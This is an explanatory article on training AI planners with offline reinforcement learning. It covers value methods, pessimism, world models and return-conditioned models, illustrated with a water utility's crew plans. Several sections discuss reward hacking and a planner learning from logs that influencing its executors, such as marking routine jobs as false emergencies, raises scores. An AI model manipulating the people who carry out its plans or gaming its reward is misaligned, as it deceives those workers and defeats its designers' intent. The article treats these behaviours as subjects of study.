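# Training AI planners on recorded outcomes, without feedback from the execution of their own plans

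## What does it mean to train a planner only on recorded outcomes?

An AI planner produces plans for people or machines to carry out. These executors may follow a plan, change it, delay it or refuse it. One way to train a planner is reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to choose actions that earn a high score. In its classic form, the system acts, receives a score for what happened, and adjusts. Developers can also train a planner only on a fixed record of past plans and their outcomes, so that it never learns from the results of its own plans.

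### From a request to a row in a log

Suppose a water utility uses a planner to write work plans for its maintenance crews. On Monday a dispatcher reports that pump 14 is vibrating, a crew of two is free, and the depot has no spare bearing. The planner writes a one-page plan telling the crew to isolate the pump, inspect the bearing, order a replacement and restart the pump at half speed. The crew does all of this, though in a different order, and the pump is out of service for two hours. On Wednesday the bearing arrives, the planner writes a second plan, and the crew takes five hours to fit the part. Thirty days later the pump is still running. By then the utility's software has stored two rows, each with a situation, a plan and a result. A few years of such rows make up a log. Later sections return to this example because a person carries out the planner's chosen action, which is not the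 case in many textbook examples.

Reinforcement learning has its own words for the parts. The *state* is the situation in which the planner must choose (a vibrating pump, a free crew, no bearing). The *action* is the choice, here a whole plan, however many steps it lists. The *reward* is a number that scores what came of the action. If the utility takes off one point for each hour out of service and adds twenty for a repair that holds for thirty days, Monday's plan earns −2 and Wednesday's earns −5 + 20 = 15. The *return* is the total over the episode, which in this case runs from the first request about the pump to the last result:

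$$R = \sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t = -2 + 15 = 13$$

Many formulations also multiply the reward at step *t* by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so that late rewards count for less.

A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, usually written $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability of action *a* in state *s*. Training adjusts the policy to increase its expected return. The *behaviour policy* is whoever or whatever chose the actions in the log. At the utility, human dispatchers chose them over several years, each with their own habits. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) notes that the behaviour policy may be unknown. A log of plans, for example, may not record how the dispatchers decided. The white paper *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) instead uses "behavioral policy" for the rule that the trained system itself follows.

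The standard model, the Markov decision process, has no separate symbol for the crew. It holds that after action *a* in state *s* the world moves to a new state *s′* with probability $T(s' \mid s, a)$. *T* covers everything that happens between the plan and the next state, so the crew's reading of the plan, their reordering of it and any refusal are part of "the environment", along with the wear on the bearing. The model therefore doesn't distinguish a plan that scores well because it suits the pump from one that scores well because of how it influences the crew. Gilbert and colleagues' white paper treats this as a matter of design, since whoever defines the state and the observations decides whether to include people and their behaviour. It links that decision to privacy and behavioural manipulation.

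### Online, off-policy and offline training

Levine and colleagues set three arrangements side by side, and the utility could use any of them.

Under *online* training, the current version of the planner writes this week's plans, the crews carry them out, and the rewards update the planner before it writes next week's. A purely online planner learns only from *execution feedback*, the training signal produced by carrying out its own plans.

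In *off-policy* training, the policy being trained need not be the one that chose the recorded actions. The developers store each week's rows in a buffer, and each new version learns from the whole buffer, which holds plans by all the earlier versions and perhaps by human dispatchers too. The planner still gets feedback from the execution of its own plans, because the crews carry out each new version's plans and the developers add the results to the buffer.

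In *offline* training, the developers collect the data once, before training starts, and do not alter it. They deploy the policy only after training has ended. The utility would export records of five years of jobs that its dispatchers planned, train the planner on them, and only then give a plan to a crew. If that plan went badly, the failure would not change the planner's parameters. Some papers call this "batch" reinforcement learning. Levine and colleagues avoid that name as confusing, and so does Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, because some batch methods keep gathering data between rounds.

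The three differ in how they get their data, and may all use the same learning algorithm. Levine and colleagues give a generic recipe for Q-learning, a standard method that estimates how much return each action will bring. It alternates between collecting *S* new steps of experience and updating the estimates. With a buffer of old data and *S* set to zero, the same recipe becomes an offline method, though they warn that it is not always an effective one. Telling whether a planner had execution feedback therefore requires knowing where its data came from and when it was collected, not just which algorithm it used.

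Some cases are borderline because they depend on what counts as training. Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, count only changes to a policy's parameters. By that definition, a planner with frozen parameters could read last week's crew reports as part of today's request, write a different plan because of them, and still have had no execution feedback. Ni and colleagues also observe that developers of language models and robots now routinely follow offline training with some way of learning from later experience, which can include online reinforcement learning. "Offline" then describes one stage in a system's history, and what is true of the planner at the end of that stage may no longer be true when crews use it.

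### Why anyone would close the log

The plainest reason to train a planner only on recorded outcomes is danger. An online learner has to try things to find out how they score, and its early attempts are almost bound to be bad. Levine and colleagues write that clinicians would hesitate to let even a fully trained policy treat a patient, and that a partly trained one would be out of the question, whereas treatment histories, with the physicians' choices as the recorded actions, already exist. A half-trained planner that sends a crew to the wrong valve poses the same problem on a smaller scale. In *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Prudencio, Maximo and Colombini (2022) write that a wide range of fields remains closed to ordinary reinforcement learning because live interaction is costly and dangerous. Shao's examples include driving, medical treatment and loan decisions.

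Live trials can also be slow. The utility must wait thirty days to know whether a repair has held. If its planner needed a hundred consecutive rounds of plan, result and adjustment, the training would take more than eight years.

Training on recorded outcomes can also save money. A system that learns through conversation needs live people to talk to, and Levine and colleagues note that this may be prohibitively expensive at the scale training requires. A company whose staff already handle such conversations can simply record them, and a utility with five years of work orders has already paid for its log. More generally, much of the progress in machine learning has come from training on ever larger datasets, and a method that must generate its own experience cannot easily do the same.

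Gilbert and colleagues expected in 2022 that companies would begin with offline methods because these carry less risk than full trial and error. This is a forecast about motives, but it fits the reasons above, which have little to do with the planner's incentives. If training on a closed log makes a planner less likely to manipulate its executors, that is mostly a side effect of a choice developers make for other reasons.

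### Two families of method, and plain imitation

Offline reinforcement learning, in the narrow sense, estimates from the log the return each action would lead to and then favours actions with high estimates. Many of these methods deliberately give low scores to actions about which the log holds little or no evidence.

A return-conditioned model learns which actions preceded each level of return, and its users then ask it for actions that go with a high return. *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (Schmidhuber, 2019) and *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues, 2019) proposed training systems to follow commands such as "obtain so much total reward in so much time". *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to closed logs, using the type of neural network that underlies language models.

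Chen and colleagues present their model as a form of offline reinforcement learning, which it is in the broad sense, since it learns a high-return policy from a log alone. The narrow sense is useful because it separates two families of methods that fail in different ways.

Both need a baseline, and the natural one is imitation, also called behavioural cloning. An imitator learns from states and actions and ignores rewards. At the utility, it would learn to write whatever plan a dispatcher would probably have written, good or bad. To support a claim that a method has learned from outcomes, researchers therefore have to show that it beats a system that never saw them.

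Chen and colleagues ran this comparison on simulated walking and hopping robots, with scores scaled so that 100 matches an expert. Some of their logs came from a single mediocre policy. On these, the two models performed about equally across three robots. The return-conditioned model scored 42.6, 67.6 and 74.0, and the imitator scored 43.1, 63.9 and 77.3. Other logs contained everything a learning system had recorded while improving to that mediocre level. With these, the return-conditioned model scored 36.6, 82.7 and 66.6 on the same robots, and the imitator scored 4.3, 27.6 and 36.9. The mixed logs were also smaller, so their mix of good and bad conduct may not explain the whole difference. Still, the pattern is what one would expect, because outcomes help a model distinguish good conduct from bad and so add little when all the recorded conduct is of similar quality, as it might be at a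 utility whose dispatchers all plan alike.

One compromise is to imitate only the best-scoring part of the log. When Chen and colleagues tried this with the top 10, 25 or 40 per cent, it could match or beat other offline methods on the benchmarks with plentiful data. They do not consider it a realistic approach, though, because finding the right percentage requires trying out the resulting policies. Whatever the training method, developers who train ten planners on one closed log, test each with real crews and keep the best are using feedback from the planners' own plans, to select a planner rather than to train one.

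### Incentive and cost

Gilbert and colleagues argue that a policy trained offline, which cannot explore and collect its own data, is less prone to reward hacking (getting a high score in ways the designers did not intend). They also argue that such a policy is more exposed to drift, as the world changes and the data no longer matches it. They do not test either claim.

Levine and colleagues also claim that the extent of possible reward hacking can be understood from the dataset, which matters a good deal for a planner. Suppose some of the utility's dispatchers used to describe routine jobs as emergencies, and crews finished those jobs sooner. This is influence on execution, meaning an effect of the plan on the crew's conduct beyond telling them what to do. In the log, the false emergencies have higher returns. A planner trained only on this log has never pressured a crew, so it can't learn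 from the consequences of its own influence, but it can still learn from the record that influence raises returns. Levine and colleagues' own example of a conversational system is a shop's chatbot that aims to persuade users to buy, and in a log of such conversations, the high returns come from successful influence. So the first question is which part, if any, of a planner's incentive to influence how its plans are carried out survives without execution feedback.

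A planner trained only on recorded outcomes gets no correction when it misjudges a plan unlike those in the log. To do better than the dispatchers, it must at some point write plans that they did not write. Levine and colleagues describe this as answering "what if" questions, which may have no direct answer in the log. An online planner that overrates a shortcut will propose it, get a poor result and correct the estimate. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, identify this corrective feedback loop as what offline learning critically lacks. They trained pairs of identically built networks on the same video-game data in the same order, with only one of each pair choosing the moves, and the passive one generally failed to learn the game adequately. An offline planner is always in the passive position, so it will keep overrating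 the shortcut until a crew tries it. For this reason, much of the design of offline methods is aimed at keeping the planner close to what the log contains.

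## How does offline reinforcement learning turn a log into a planner?

Offline reinforcement learning, in the narrow sense, relies on estimates of the return each plan would bring. These estimates let a planner find plans that no dispatcher followed from start to finish. They also cause the method's characteristic failure, because they are least reliable for plans that nobody has tried.

### Values and the Bellman update

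Researchers write the estimate as $Q(s,a)$, the expected return from taking action *a* in state *s* and following a given policy from then on. At the water utility, it is the number of points a job is expected to bring from this plan to the end.

The simplest way to estimate it would be to average the returns of all recorded episodes in which a dispatcher took action *a* in state *s*. But this charges each plan with whatever happened to follow it, including other people's later mistakes. The *Bellman update*, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, works on single rows of the log instead. A row contains a state, an action, a reward *r* and the next state *s′*. The new estimate is the reward plus the value of the best action in the next state, according to the current estimates:

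$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

If the episode ends with that row, the second term is zero.

Suppose a small log contains three episodes and three pump states (vibrating, leaking and dismantled), with the same scoring as before. In the first episode, a crew dismantles a vibrating pump (−2) and greases the old bearing (−1), but the repair fails, for a return of −3. In the second, a crew dismantles a leaking pump (−4) and fits a new bearing (−5 + 20 = 15), for a return of 11. In the third, a crew leaves a vibrating pump running at half speed, for a return of 0. All estimates start at zero, $\gamma$ is 1, and each update uses the values from the previous column.

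| State and action | Reward | Next state | First update | Second update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vibrating: dismantle | −2 | dismantled | −2 | 13 |
| Vibrating: run at half speed | 0 | end | 0 | 0 |
| Leaking: dismantle | −4 | dismantled | −4 | 11 |
| Dismantled: grease old bearing | −1 | end | −1 | −1 |
| Dismantled: fit new bearing | 15 | end | 15 | 15 |

After the first update, running a vibrating pump at half speed has a higher estimated value than dismantling it, 0 against −2. This agrees with the recorded returns, since the only crew that dismantled a vibrating pump had a return of −3. The second update adds the value of the best action for a dismantled pump, which is 15, so dismantling a vibrating pump is now worth −2 + 15 = 13 and becomes the better choice. The resulting plan is to dismantle the vibrating pump and fit a new bearing, a sequence that appears in no recorded episode.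 A planner that imitated the best recorded episode for a vibrating pump would have left it at half speed.

Researchers call this *stitching*. *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Levine and Dragan, 2023) illustrates it with a cooking game. In one recorded game, a player puts a plate on a counter. In another, a player picks up a nearby plate. A planner can combine the two to infer that putting a plate next to a partner may get the partner to serve the soup, even though neither player intended this. The update is the same whether the intermediate state is a dismantled pump or a partner with a plate within reach.

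Stitching can give wrong values when the description of the state where the episodes meet omits something that affects what can happen next. For example, the crew with the leaking pump might have had a spare bearing in the van when the crew with the vibrating pump did not. If the log records both situations as "dismantled", the value of 13 is wrong.

### Why the maximum goes wrong

In the pump example, the maximum covered two actions that crews had tried. A realistic planner uses a neural network to estimate values, and the network will output a number for any plan, including reusing a bearing from another pump or skipping the inspection. When there are too many actions to compare one by one, as with whole pages of text, developers train a second network to produce actions with high values and use its choices in place of the maximum.

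*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) describes the resulting mismatch. Training fits the value estimates only to actions that the behaviour policy took, but the update uses the estimated values of actions that the new policy would take. As training pushes the new policy towards high estimated values, the policy favours unrecorded actions whose estimates are too high.

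A small calculation gives an idea of the size of the error. Take ten untried actions, each with a true value of 0, and suppose that each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. No single estimate is biased. The highest of the ten, however, has an expected value of

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x \cdot 10\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^9\,dx \approx 1.54,$$

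where $\varphi$ is the normal density and $\Phi$ the probability of an error below *x*. The chance that all ten errors are negative is one in 1,024, so the maximum is almost always too high. With a hundred actions its expected value is about 2.5, and with a thousand about 3.2. Errors for similar plans will tend to go together, which makes the real figures lower than these, but a planner that writes text has far more than a thousand plans to choose from.

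The Bellman update then carries the error backwards by including the inflated value in the target for the previous action, where another maximum can add another error. If five consecutive steps each added 1.54, the estimated return would be nearly 8 for a course of action whose true return is zero.

An online learner would try the action, get 0 and lower the estimate, but a closed log has no row for that action. Kumar and colleagues add that, during training, this problem affects only unrecorded actions in recorded states, because the update never uses a state that is absent from the log. Unrecorded states become a problem once the finished policy leads to them.

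### Keeping the planner close to the log

The standard remedies date from 2019 to 2021, and all of them make a planner less willing to depart from the log. One restricts the choice of actions. Ni and colleagues cite work by Fujimoto and colleagues from 2019 as an example of such a policy constraint. In its simplest form, the constraint limits the maximum to actions that the behaviour policy took with more than some small probability $\epsilon$ in that state:

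$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \max_{a' :\, \Pr_D(a' \mid s') > \epsilon} Q(s',a')$$

Here $\Pr_D$ is the frequency of an action in the log. The ten untried actions are excluded, but stitching still works because each piece of the stitched route is in the log. Simple counting doesn't work for written plans, because hardly any two are identical. Developers would need a model of how likely the dispatchers were to write a given plan, and that model can be wrong too.

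Another remedy, called *pessimism*, keeps every action available but lowers the scores of those with little evidence. *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (2022) analyses an algorithm for problems small enough to tabulate, which subtracts a penalty in every Bellman update. Suppose, in the pump example, that the penalty is $10/\sqrt{n}$, where *n* is the number of times the action appears in that state, and that the log now has a hundred cases of running a vibrating pump at half speed but still only one of each other action. Fitting a new bearing then has a value of 15 − 10 = 5, and dismantling a vibrating pump has a value of −2 − 10 + 5 = −7. Running at half speed has a value of −1, so the planner chooses it over a route worth 13 without the penalties. With twenty-five rows for each step of that route, the penalties fall to 2, the value of dismantling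 rises to 9, and the planner chooses it again. The stronger the penalty, the more examples of a good plan the log must hold before the planner will use it.

Counting does not carry over to neural networks, and Kumar and colleagues designed *Conservative Q-Learning* (CQL) to get a similar effect without it. CQL adds a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

$$\min_Q \; \alpha \Big( \mathbb{E}_{s \sim D,\, a \sim \mu}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim D,\, a \sim \hat{\beta}}[Q(s,a)] \Big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s') \sim D}\Big[\big(Q(s,a) - y\big)^2\Big]$$

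The last term is the ordinary loss, which pulls each estimate towards its Bellman target *y*, the reward plus the discounted value of what follows. The bracket contains the penalty, and $\alpha$ sets its strength. The first part of the penalty lowers the values of actions drawn from $\mu$, which developers choose to favour the actions with the highest current estimates. The second part raises the values of actions that the behaviour policy $\hat{\beta}$ took.

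In a common version, the first part of the bracket becomes $\log \sum_a \exp Q(s,a)$, a smooth approximation of the maximum. Suppose a state has one recorded action with a value of 3 and one unrecorded action with a value of 5. The unrecorded action has a weight of $e^5/(e^5+e^3) \approx 0.88$, so the penalty lowers its value with a gradient of size $0.88\alpha$ and raises the recorded action's value with a gradient of the same size. Only the recorded action has a Bellman target to counter the penalty, so the unrecorded action's value keeps falling until it is well below the other, where its weight and the gradient approach zero.

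Kumar and colleagues prove that for a large enough $\alpha$, the downward push alone makes every estimate in a recorded state a lower bound on the true value. Levine and colleagues note that these estimates tend to be too low. Adding the upward push gives a tighter bound, but the bound is guaranteed only for the average value of the policy's own choices, and the estimates for frequently recorded actions may still be too high. The $\alpha$ needed for the guarantee shrinks as the log grows. The drawback of raising it further than necessary is that a larger $\alpha$ moves the policy towards the recorded actions, as *Exclusively Penalized Q-learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains. With a very large $\alpha$, the planner comes close to imitating the log.

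Kostrikov, Nair and Levine proposed *Implicit Q-Learning* (IQL) in 2021. It avoids looking up unrecorded actions at all. In place of the maximum over all actions, it uses an upper average of the values of those the log contains. This average, an *expectile*, is the number *V* at which

$$\tau \sum_{Q > V} (Q - V) = (1-\tau) \sum_{Q < V} (V - Q)$$

The recorded actions for a dismantled pump have values of −1 and 15. With $\tau$ at 0.5, *V* is their mean, 7, and raising $\tau$ to 0.9 brings it to 13.4, close to the maximum. Dismantling a vibrating pump then has a value of −2 + 13.4 = 11.4, so IQL also finds the stitched route.

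IQL gets a policy from these values by imitating the log, giving each row a weight of $\exp(\beta(Q - V))$, where $\beta$ here sets how selective the imitation is. With $\beta$ at 0.3, the row in which the crew fits a new bearing counts about 120 times as much as the row in which it greases the old one. A current method cited in *FluxVLA Engine* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026), a report on a robotics platform, still uses this idea. It reweights the imitation of long manipulation tasks by learned estimates of how much better than usual each action is.

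### Planning inside a learned world model

Instead of learning values directly, developers can train a *world model* on the log, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and action. The planner can then practise on episodes the model simulates, including ones unlike those in the log, without anyone carrying out a plan. At the utility, the model would predict the results of a plan, and the developers could train the planner on thousands of simulated repairs.

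The problem with taking a maximum also arises here, because a planner that searches for a high predicted return will tend to find the places where the model overestimates it. Researchers call this *model exploitation*. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) gives the example of an agent in a simulated maze that passes through walls because the model never learned that it couldn't. The usual remedy is again pessimism, either through a penalty where the model is uncertain or through a limit on how far the policy may stray from recorded behaviour. *RENEW* objects that this restricts generalisation, which was the reason for having a model.

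Their alternative, published in July 2026, is to repair the model. People look at two imagined episodes and pick the more realistic one. If $\ell(\sigma)$ is the log-probability that the model gives to the transitions in episode $\sigma$, the method treats the probability of a preference for $\sigma^0$ over $\sigma^1$ as

$$P(\sigma^0 \succ \sigma^1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\ell(\sigma^0) - \ell(\sigma^1))}}$$

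and adjusts the model until its probabilities fit the choices. The question put to the annotators matters. In one illustration, an imagined route reaches the goal in three steps instead of seven by cutting through a wall. An annotator who judges success may prefer it, and the training would then reinforce the error. An annotator who judges realism would be more likely to reject it.

Such comparisons carry little information. Without guidance on which episodes to compare, the method needed about a million labels to reach errors comparable to those from a thousand recorded transitions. RENEW therefore concentrates the comparisons where several copies of the model disagree. In mazes of five by five cells, 1,600 labels raised the share of correctly predicted transitions from 83.8 to 96.5 per cent, against 89.7 per cent for unguided comparisons. In mazes of twenty by twenty, the share rose from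 87.9 to 94.9 per cent, against 93.2 per cent for unguided comparisons. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, RENEW improved the model, while unguided comparisons made it worse.

These results are limited evidence about a planner for maintenance crews. A program that knew the true transitions supplied the labels, so the experiments do not show how well people would do. The figures measure the model's accuracy, not the success of a planner that uses it. The method also relies on people's physical intuition to catch gross errors, such as a walk through a wall. If a model predicts that a crew will finish a ten-hour job in four hours because it is marked as an emergency in the plan, the prediction may be badly wrong without violating that intuition. Nobody carries out the imagined plans, so the planner still receives no execution feedback, but its training now relies on the labels as well as the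 log.

### Pessimism as an aim of its own

Pessimism is supposed to keep bad estimates from misleading a planner as it pursues reward. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) found that it can produce competent behaviour even when the reward is useless. They made three versions of standard logs, one with every reward set to zero, one with each reward replaced by a random number between 0 and 1, and one with each reward's sign reversed. They then trained planners on these logs with CQL, IQL, the Decision Transformer of Chen and colleagues, and two value-based methods with mathematically proven pessimism, ATAC and PSPI. In all, they trained about 16,000 agents and scored them by the true reward.

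The table shows ATAC's average scores on three logs of simulated robots, where 100 again matches an expert. The hopper is a one-legged robot that should move forward fast without falling, and the half-cheetah is a two-legged runner.

| Log | Recorded conduct | Imitation | True reward | Zero | Random | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, one mediocre policy | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
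| Hopper, mixed learning history | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Half-cheetah, mediocre and expert runs | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

On the first log, every wrong reward produced a better hopper than the true reward did. The oddest case is the reversed reward, which penalises the hopper for staying upright and moving forward. The ATAC hoppers trained on it stayed up for an average of 998 steps out of 1,000, against 457 in the recorded episodes, although an ordinary reward-maximiser should fall over as soon as it can.

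Li and colleagues explain this by the combination of pessimism with the way people collect data. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic method behaves approximately as if it were maximising

$$\tilde{r}(s,a) - \lambda \cdot \mathbb{1}[(s,a) \text{ is not in the log}],$$

where $\tilde{r}$ is the recorded reward, right or wrong, $\lambda$ is a large number, and the last factor is 1 for an unrecorded state and action and 0 otherwise. With a reward of zero everywhere, only the penalty is left, and the planner's whole aim is to stay within the log for as long as possible. A hopper's episode ends when it falls, so in the first log the longer episodes are also the better ones, and a policy that stays within the log is a policy that doesn't fall.

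In the other two rows, this connection is weaker. The mixed history contains many ways of staying upright, some of them slow, and the planner needs the true reward to tell them apart. The half-cheetah's episodes always last 1,000 steps, so survival is no sign of quality, and the wrong rewards led to worse results than plain imitation. More varied data usually helps, and stitching depends on it, but it also makes the planner more sensitive to errors in the reward.

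Small decisions about how to record episodes can create or destroy the connection. Li and colleagues also tested fifteen robot-arm tasks, after changing the simulator so that an episode ended when the arm succeeded. ATAC then succeeded in 82 per cent of peg-insertion trials with the true reward and 92 per cent with the reversed one, compared with 58 per cent for imitation. Li and colleagues write that without the change, successful and failed episodes would have had the same length, and the data would generally have lacked the helpful bias.

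Two features of the experiments call for caution. Li and colleagues chose the degree of pessimism separately for each log and each false reward, picking the setting that scored best under the true reward, so some information about the real task reached the planners. They also removed the moments of falling from the hopper and two-legged walker logs whenever they used a wrong reward. This made little difference to ATAC on the first log, where it scored 88.1 with the true reward and the falls removed, but it could be decisive for CQL. On the walker's log from one mediocre policy, CQL scored 81.4 with the true reward and the full log, but only 2.1 with the true reward and the falls removed. Removing the falls was enough to make it fail, so its scores of 1.2 to 14.5 with the wrong rewards may not be due to the rewards.

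Li and colleagues also claim that offline reinforcement learning is "intrinsically safe" when the log contains only safe states. To test this, they deleted every unsafe step from the logs of sixteen simulated driving and navigation tasks. ATAC stayed within the permitted level of violations on only nine of them, though the best specialised safety method for each task did so on only seven. The proof assumes, among other things, that training finds a policy that stays within the log, which may not happen in practice.

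This result could help or harm a planner. A utility whose supervisors halt dangerous jobs early has a log much like the hopper's, and a pessimistic planner trained on it might write sensible plans even if the developers had scored the jobs incorrectly. For the same reason, correcting the scores may not remove a bad habit. Li and colleagues warn that a planner may learn social biases from a log and that relabelling the rewards does not easily correct them. Whether pessimism restrains a planner's influence on its crews will also depend on how much of that influence the log already contains.

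### From caution to adaptation

Most of these methods assume that the planner won't improve after it is deployed, which is now less safe to assume. In September 2026, Ni and colleagues described pessimism as the field's dominant principle so far and argued that it is the wrong aim for systems that will keep learning after the offline stage. A pessimistic method gives unrecorded actions a probability close to zero, so the planner has little chance of trying them and discovering which ones work. Later online training may not fix this. The paper cites evidence from language models that such training often only shifts probability among behaviours the model already had, and may narrow their range further.

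They propose that offline training should produce an *adaptive policy prior*, a starting policy that takes account of what has happened so far, keeps uncertain but promising actions available, and tries something else when one of them fails. One Bayesian way to build it is to consider many possible worlds that fit the log but differ where it has no data, and train a policy to do well across them. Pessimism prepares the planner for the bad worlds among these, while the Bayesian policy can take an action partly to find out which world it is in. At the utility, it might order a cheap test of the old bearing before committing a crew to a five-hour replacement, even if no dispatcher had ever ordered that test.

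Ni and colleagues propose that the field adopt this position, and they say an adaptive planner can still be risk-averse.

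## How do return-conditioned models turn a log into a planner?

A return-conditioned model doesn't use the Bellman update or a maximum over actions, so it avoids the inflated estimates that pessimism corrects. This makes it easy to train, but it doesn't separate high returns due to a good plan from high returns due to luck, and it combines parts of different episodes poorly.

### From commands to token sequences

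The original proposals of 2019, by Schmidhuber and by Srivastava and colleagues, were for systems that learn online. Such a system acts, adds up the reward it received, and trains on its own actions as a correct example of how to get that much reward. A bad episode is still useful, because it is a good example of how to score badly. The Decision Transformer, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2021, trains only on a closed log. (A later variant, the Online Decision Transformer, also trains on its own episodes.)

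The Decision Transformer reads an episode as a sequence with three tokens for each step:

$$\hat{R}_1, s_1, a_1, \hat{R}_2, s_2, a_2, \ldots, \hat{R}_T, s_T, a_T \qquad \text{with} \qquad \hat{R}_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} r_{t'}$$

$\hat{R}_t$ is the *return-to-go*, the total reward from step *t* onwards. In the water utility's episode with the leaking pump, dismantling the pump earned −4 and fitting a new bearing earned 15. The episode's sequence is (11, leaking, dismantle, 15, dismantled, fit new bearing). The return-to-go rises from 11 to 15 because it no longer includes the −4 for dismantling.

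Training adjusts the model to make the recorded actions as probable as possible:

$$L(\pi) = -\sum_{\text{episodes}} \sum_{t} \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t, \hat{R}_t)$$

Here $s_t$ stands for the current situation and the recent history, since the model sees the last *K* steps. For actions that are numbers, such as the forces in a robot's joints, Chen and colleagues use squared error instead. They found no benefit in also training the model to predict states or returns.

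When the model is used, someone has to choose the first return-to-go. Suppose a dispatcher reports a leaking pump and enters a target of 11. The model predicts "dismantle", the crew does so, and the utility records a reward of −4. The software subtracts this from the target, which becomes 11 − (−4) = 15, and the model then predicts "fit new bearing". The model receives the result of the first plan as input, but its parameters don't change.

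The Decision Transformer averaged 74.7 on nine logs of simulated robots, against 63.9 for Conservative Q-Learning (CQL). Chen and colleagues also tested it on four video games, using 1 per cent of an earlier system's recorded play. They describe it as comparable to CQL on three. On the fourth, Q*bert, it scored 15.4 and CQL scored 104.2, on a scale where 100 matches a professional player.

The transformer may matter less than the conditioning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes RvS, a model by Emmons and colleagues that replaces the transformer with a small ordinary network. RvS matches the Decision Transformer on most of the robot tasks with far fewer parameters.

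The Trajectory Transformer of Janner, Li and Levine, also from 2021, predicts states as well as actions. It uses beam search instead of a target return, extending several candidate sequences step by step and keeping the most promising. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) excludes it from the return-conditioned family because it plans inside the learned model. At the utility, the Trajectory Transformer would predict what the crew finds after dismantling the pump, compare several continuations, and propose the first step of the best one. Like any search inside a world model, this can favour sequences in which the model's predictions are too optimistic.

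### Reweighting what the dispatchers did

With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the training loss is lowest when the model reproduces the frequencies in the log. Brandfonbrener and colleagues use this to write down the policy that the method is aiming for. Let $\beta(a \mid s)$ be the behaviour policy and *g* the requested return. By the definition of conditional probability,

$$\pi(a \mid s, g) = \frac{P(a, g \mid s)}{P(g \mid s)} = \beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{P(g \mid s, a)}{P(g \mid s)}.$$

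A return-conditioned model weights each plan by how often the dispatchers chose it in this situation, multiplied by how much more likely the requested return was after that plan than in general.

Suppose the log contains a hundred vibrating pumps. The dispatchers ordered inspections for eighty of them and immediate bearing replacements for twenty. Eight of the inspections and eight of the replacements were followed by a return of 13, which is 16 per cent of all cases. When conditioned on a return of 13, the model selects an inspection with probability 0.8 × 0.10/0.16 = 0.5 and a replacement with probability 0.2 × 0.40/0.16 = 0.5. The probabilities are equal because a replacement was four times as likely to bring that return, but the dispatchers ordered it a quarter as often.

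If no dispatcher ever chose a plan, $\beta$ is zero and the formula gives that plan zero probability, whatever return the user requests. This keeps the planner near the log without a penalty. However, if no episode in the log had the requested return, the denominator is zero and the formula gives no answer, but a neural network will still produce one by extrapolation.

The formula does not use an action's average return. $P(g \mid s, a)$ is the frequency of outcome $g$ after action $a$ in state $s$, so what happened when $g$ did not occur has no effect.

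### When a high return was luck

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, show what follows from this with a small gambling game. The player has three actions, which the log contains equally often. One always pays 1. The other two are gambles, and one of these sometimes pays 1 but loses 2.5 on average. Among the recorded episodes with a return of 1, two-thirds took the safe action and one-third took this gamble. A model asked for a return of 1 copies these proportions and earns, on average,

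$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times (-2.5) \approx -0.17.$$

The reweighting formula explains the one-third figure. The safe action always returns 1, so the gamble must return 1 half of the time to appear half as often among the successes, which makes it a third of them. Its average return is −2.5, so its other outcomes must average −6. Those losses are in the log, but they belong to episodes with a different return. They therefore don't affect what the model does when conditioned on a return of 1, and more data of the same kind doesn't help.

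Asking a return-conditioned model for a higher return can lower the average return it gets. *Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which one action has a 1% chance of returning 100 and otherwise returns 0, while another always returns 10. A model asked for 100 takes the first action and averages 1. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* explains that conditioning on a high return favours actions that occasionally return a lot over actions with a high average return.

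Paster and colleagues argue that this problem didn't show up in most benchmarks because the simulated robots and video games are deterministic or nearly so, and an action sequence that worked once will work again. They built three tasks that involve chance and compared the Decision Transformer with CQL and with ESPER, their own remedy. The table gives each method's best average return, where the highest possible is 1.

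| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 (simplified) | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The result on the gambling game is close to the calculated −0.17, given a standard deviation of 0.24 between training runs. CQL solves the game because it estimates averages. The Decision Transformer's figure for Connect Four is doubtful because, according to the same paper's text, the return-conditioned model could not get above 0.2, and a version with a small network scored 0.24. On 2048, a puzzle in which new tiles appear at random, the return-conditioned model performed the same whether it was trained on 5 per cent of the log or on all five million steps.

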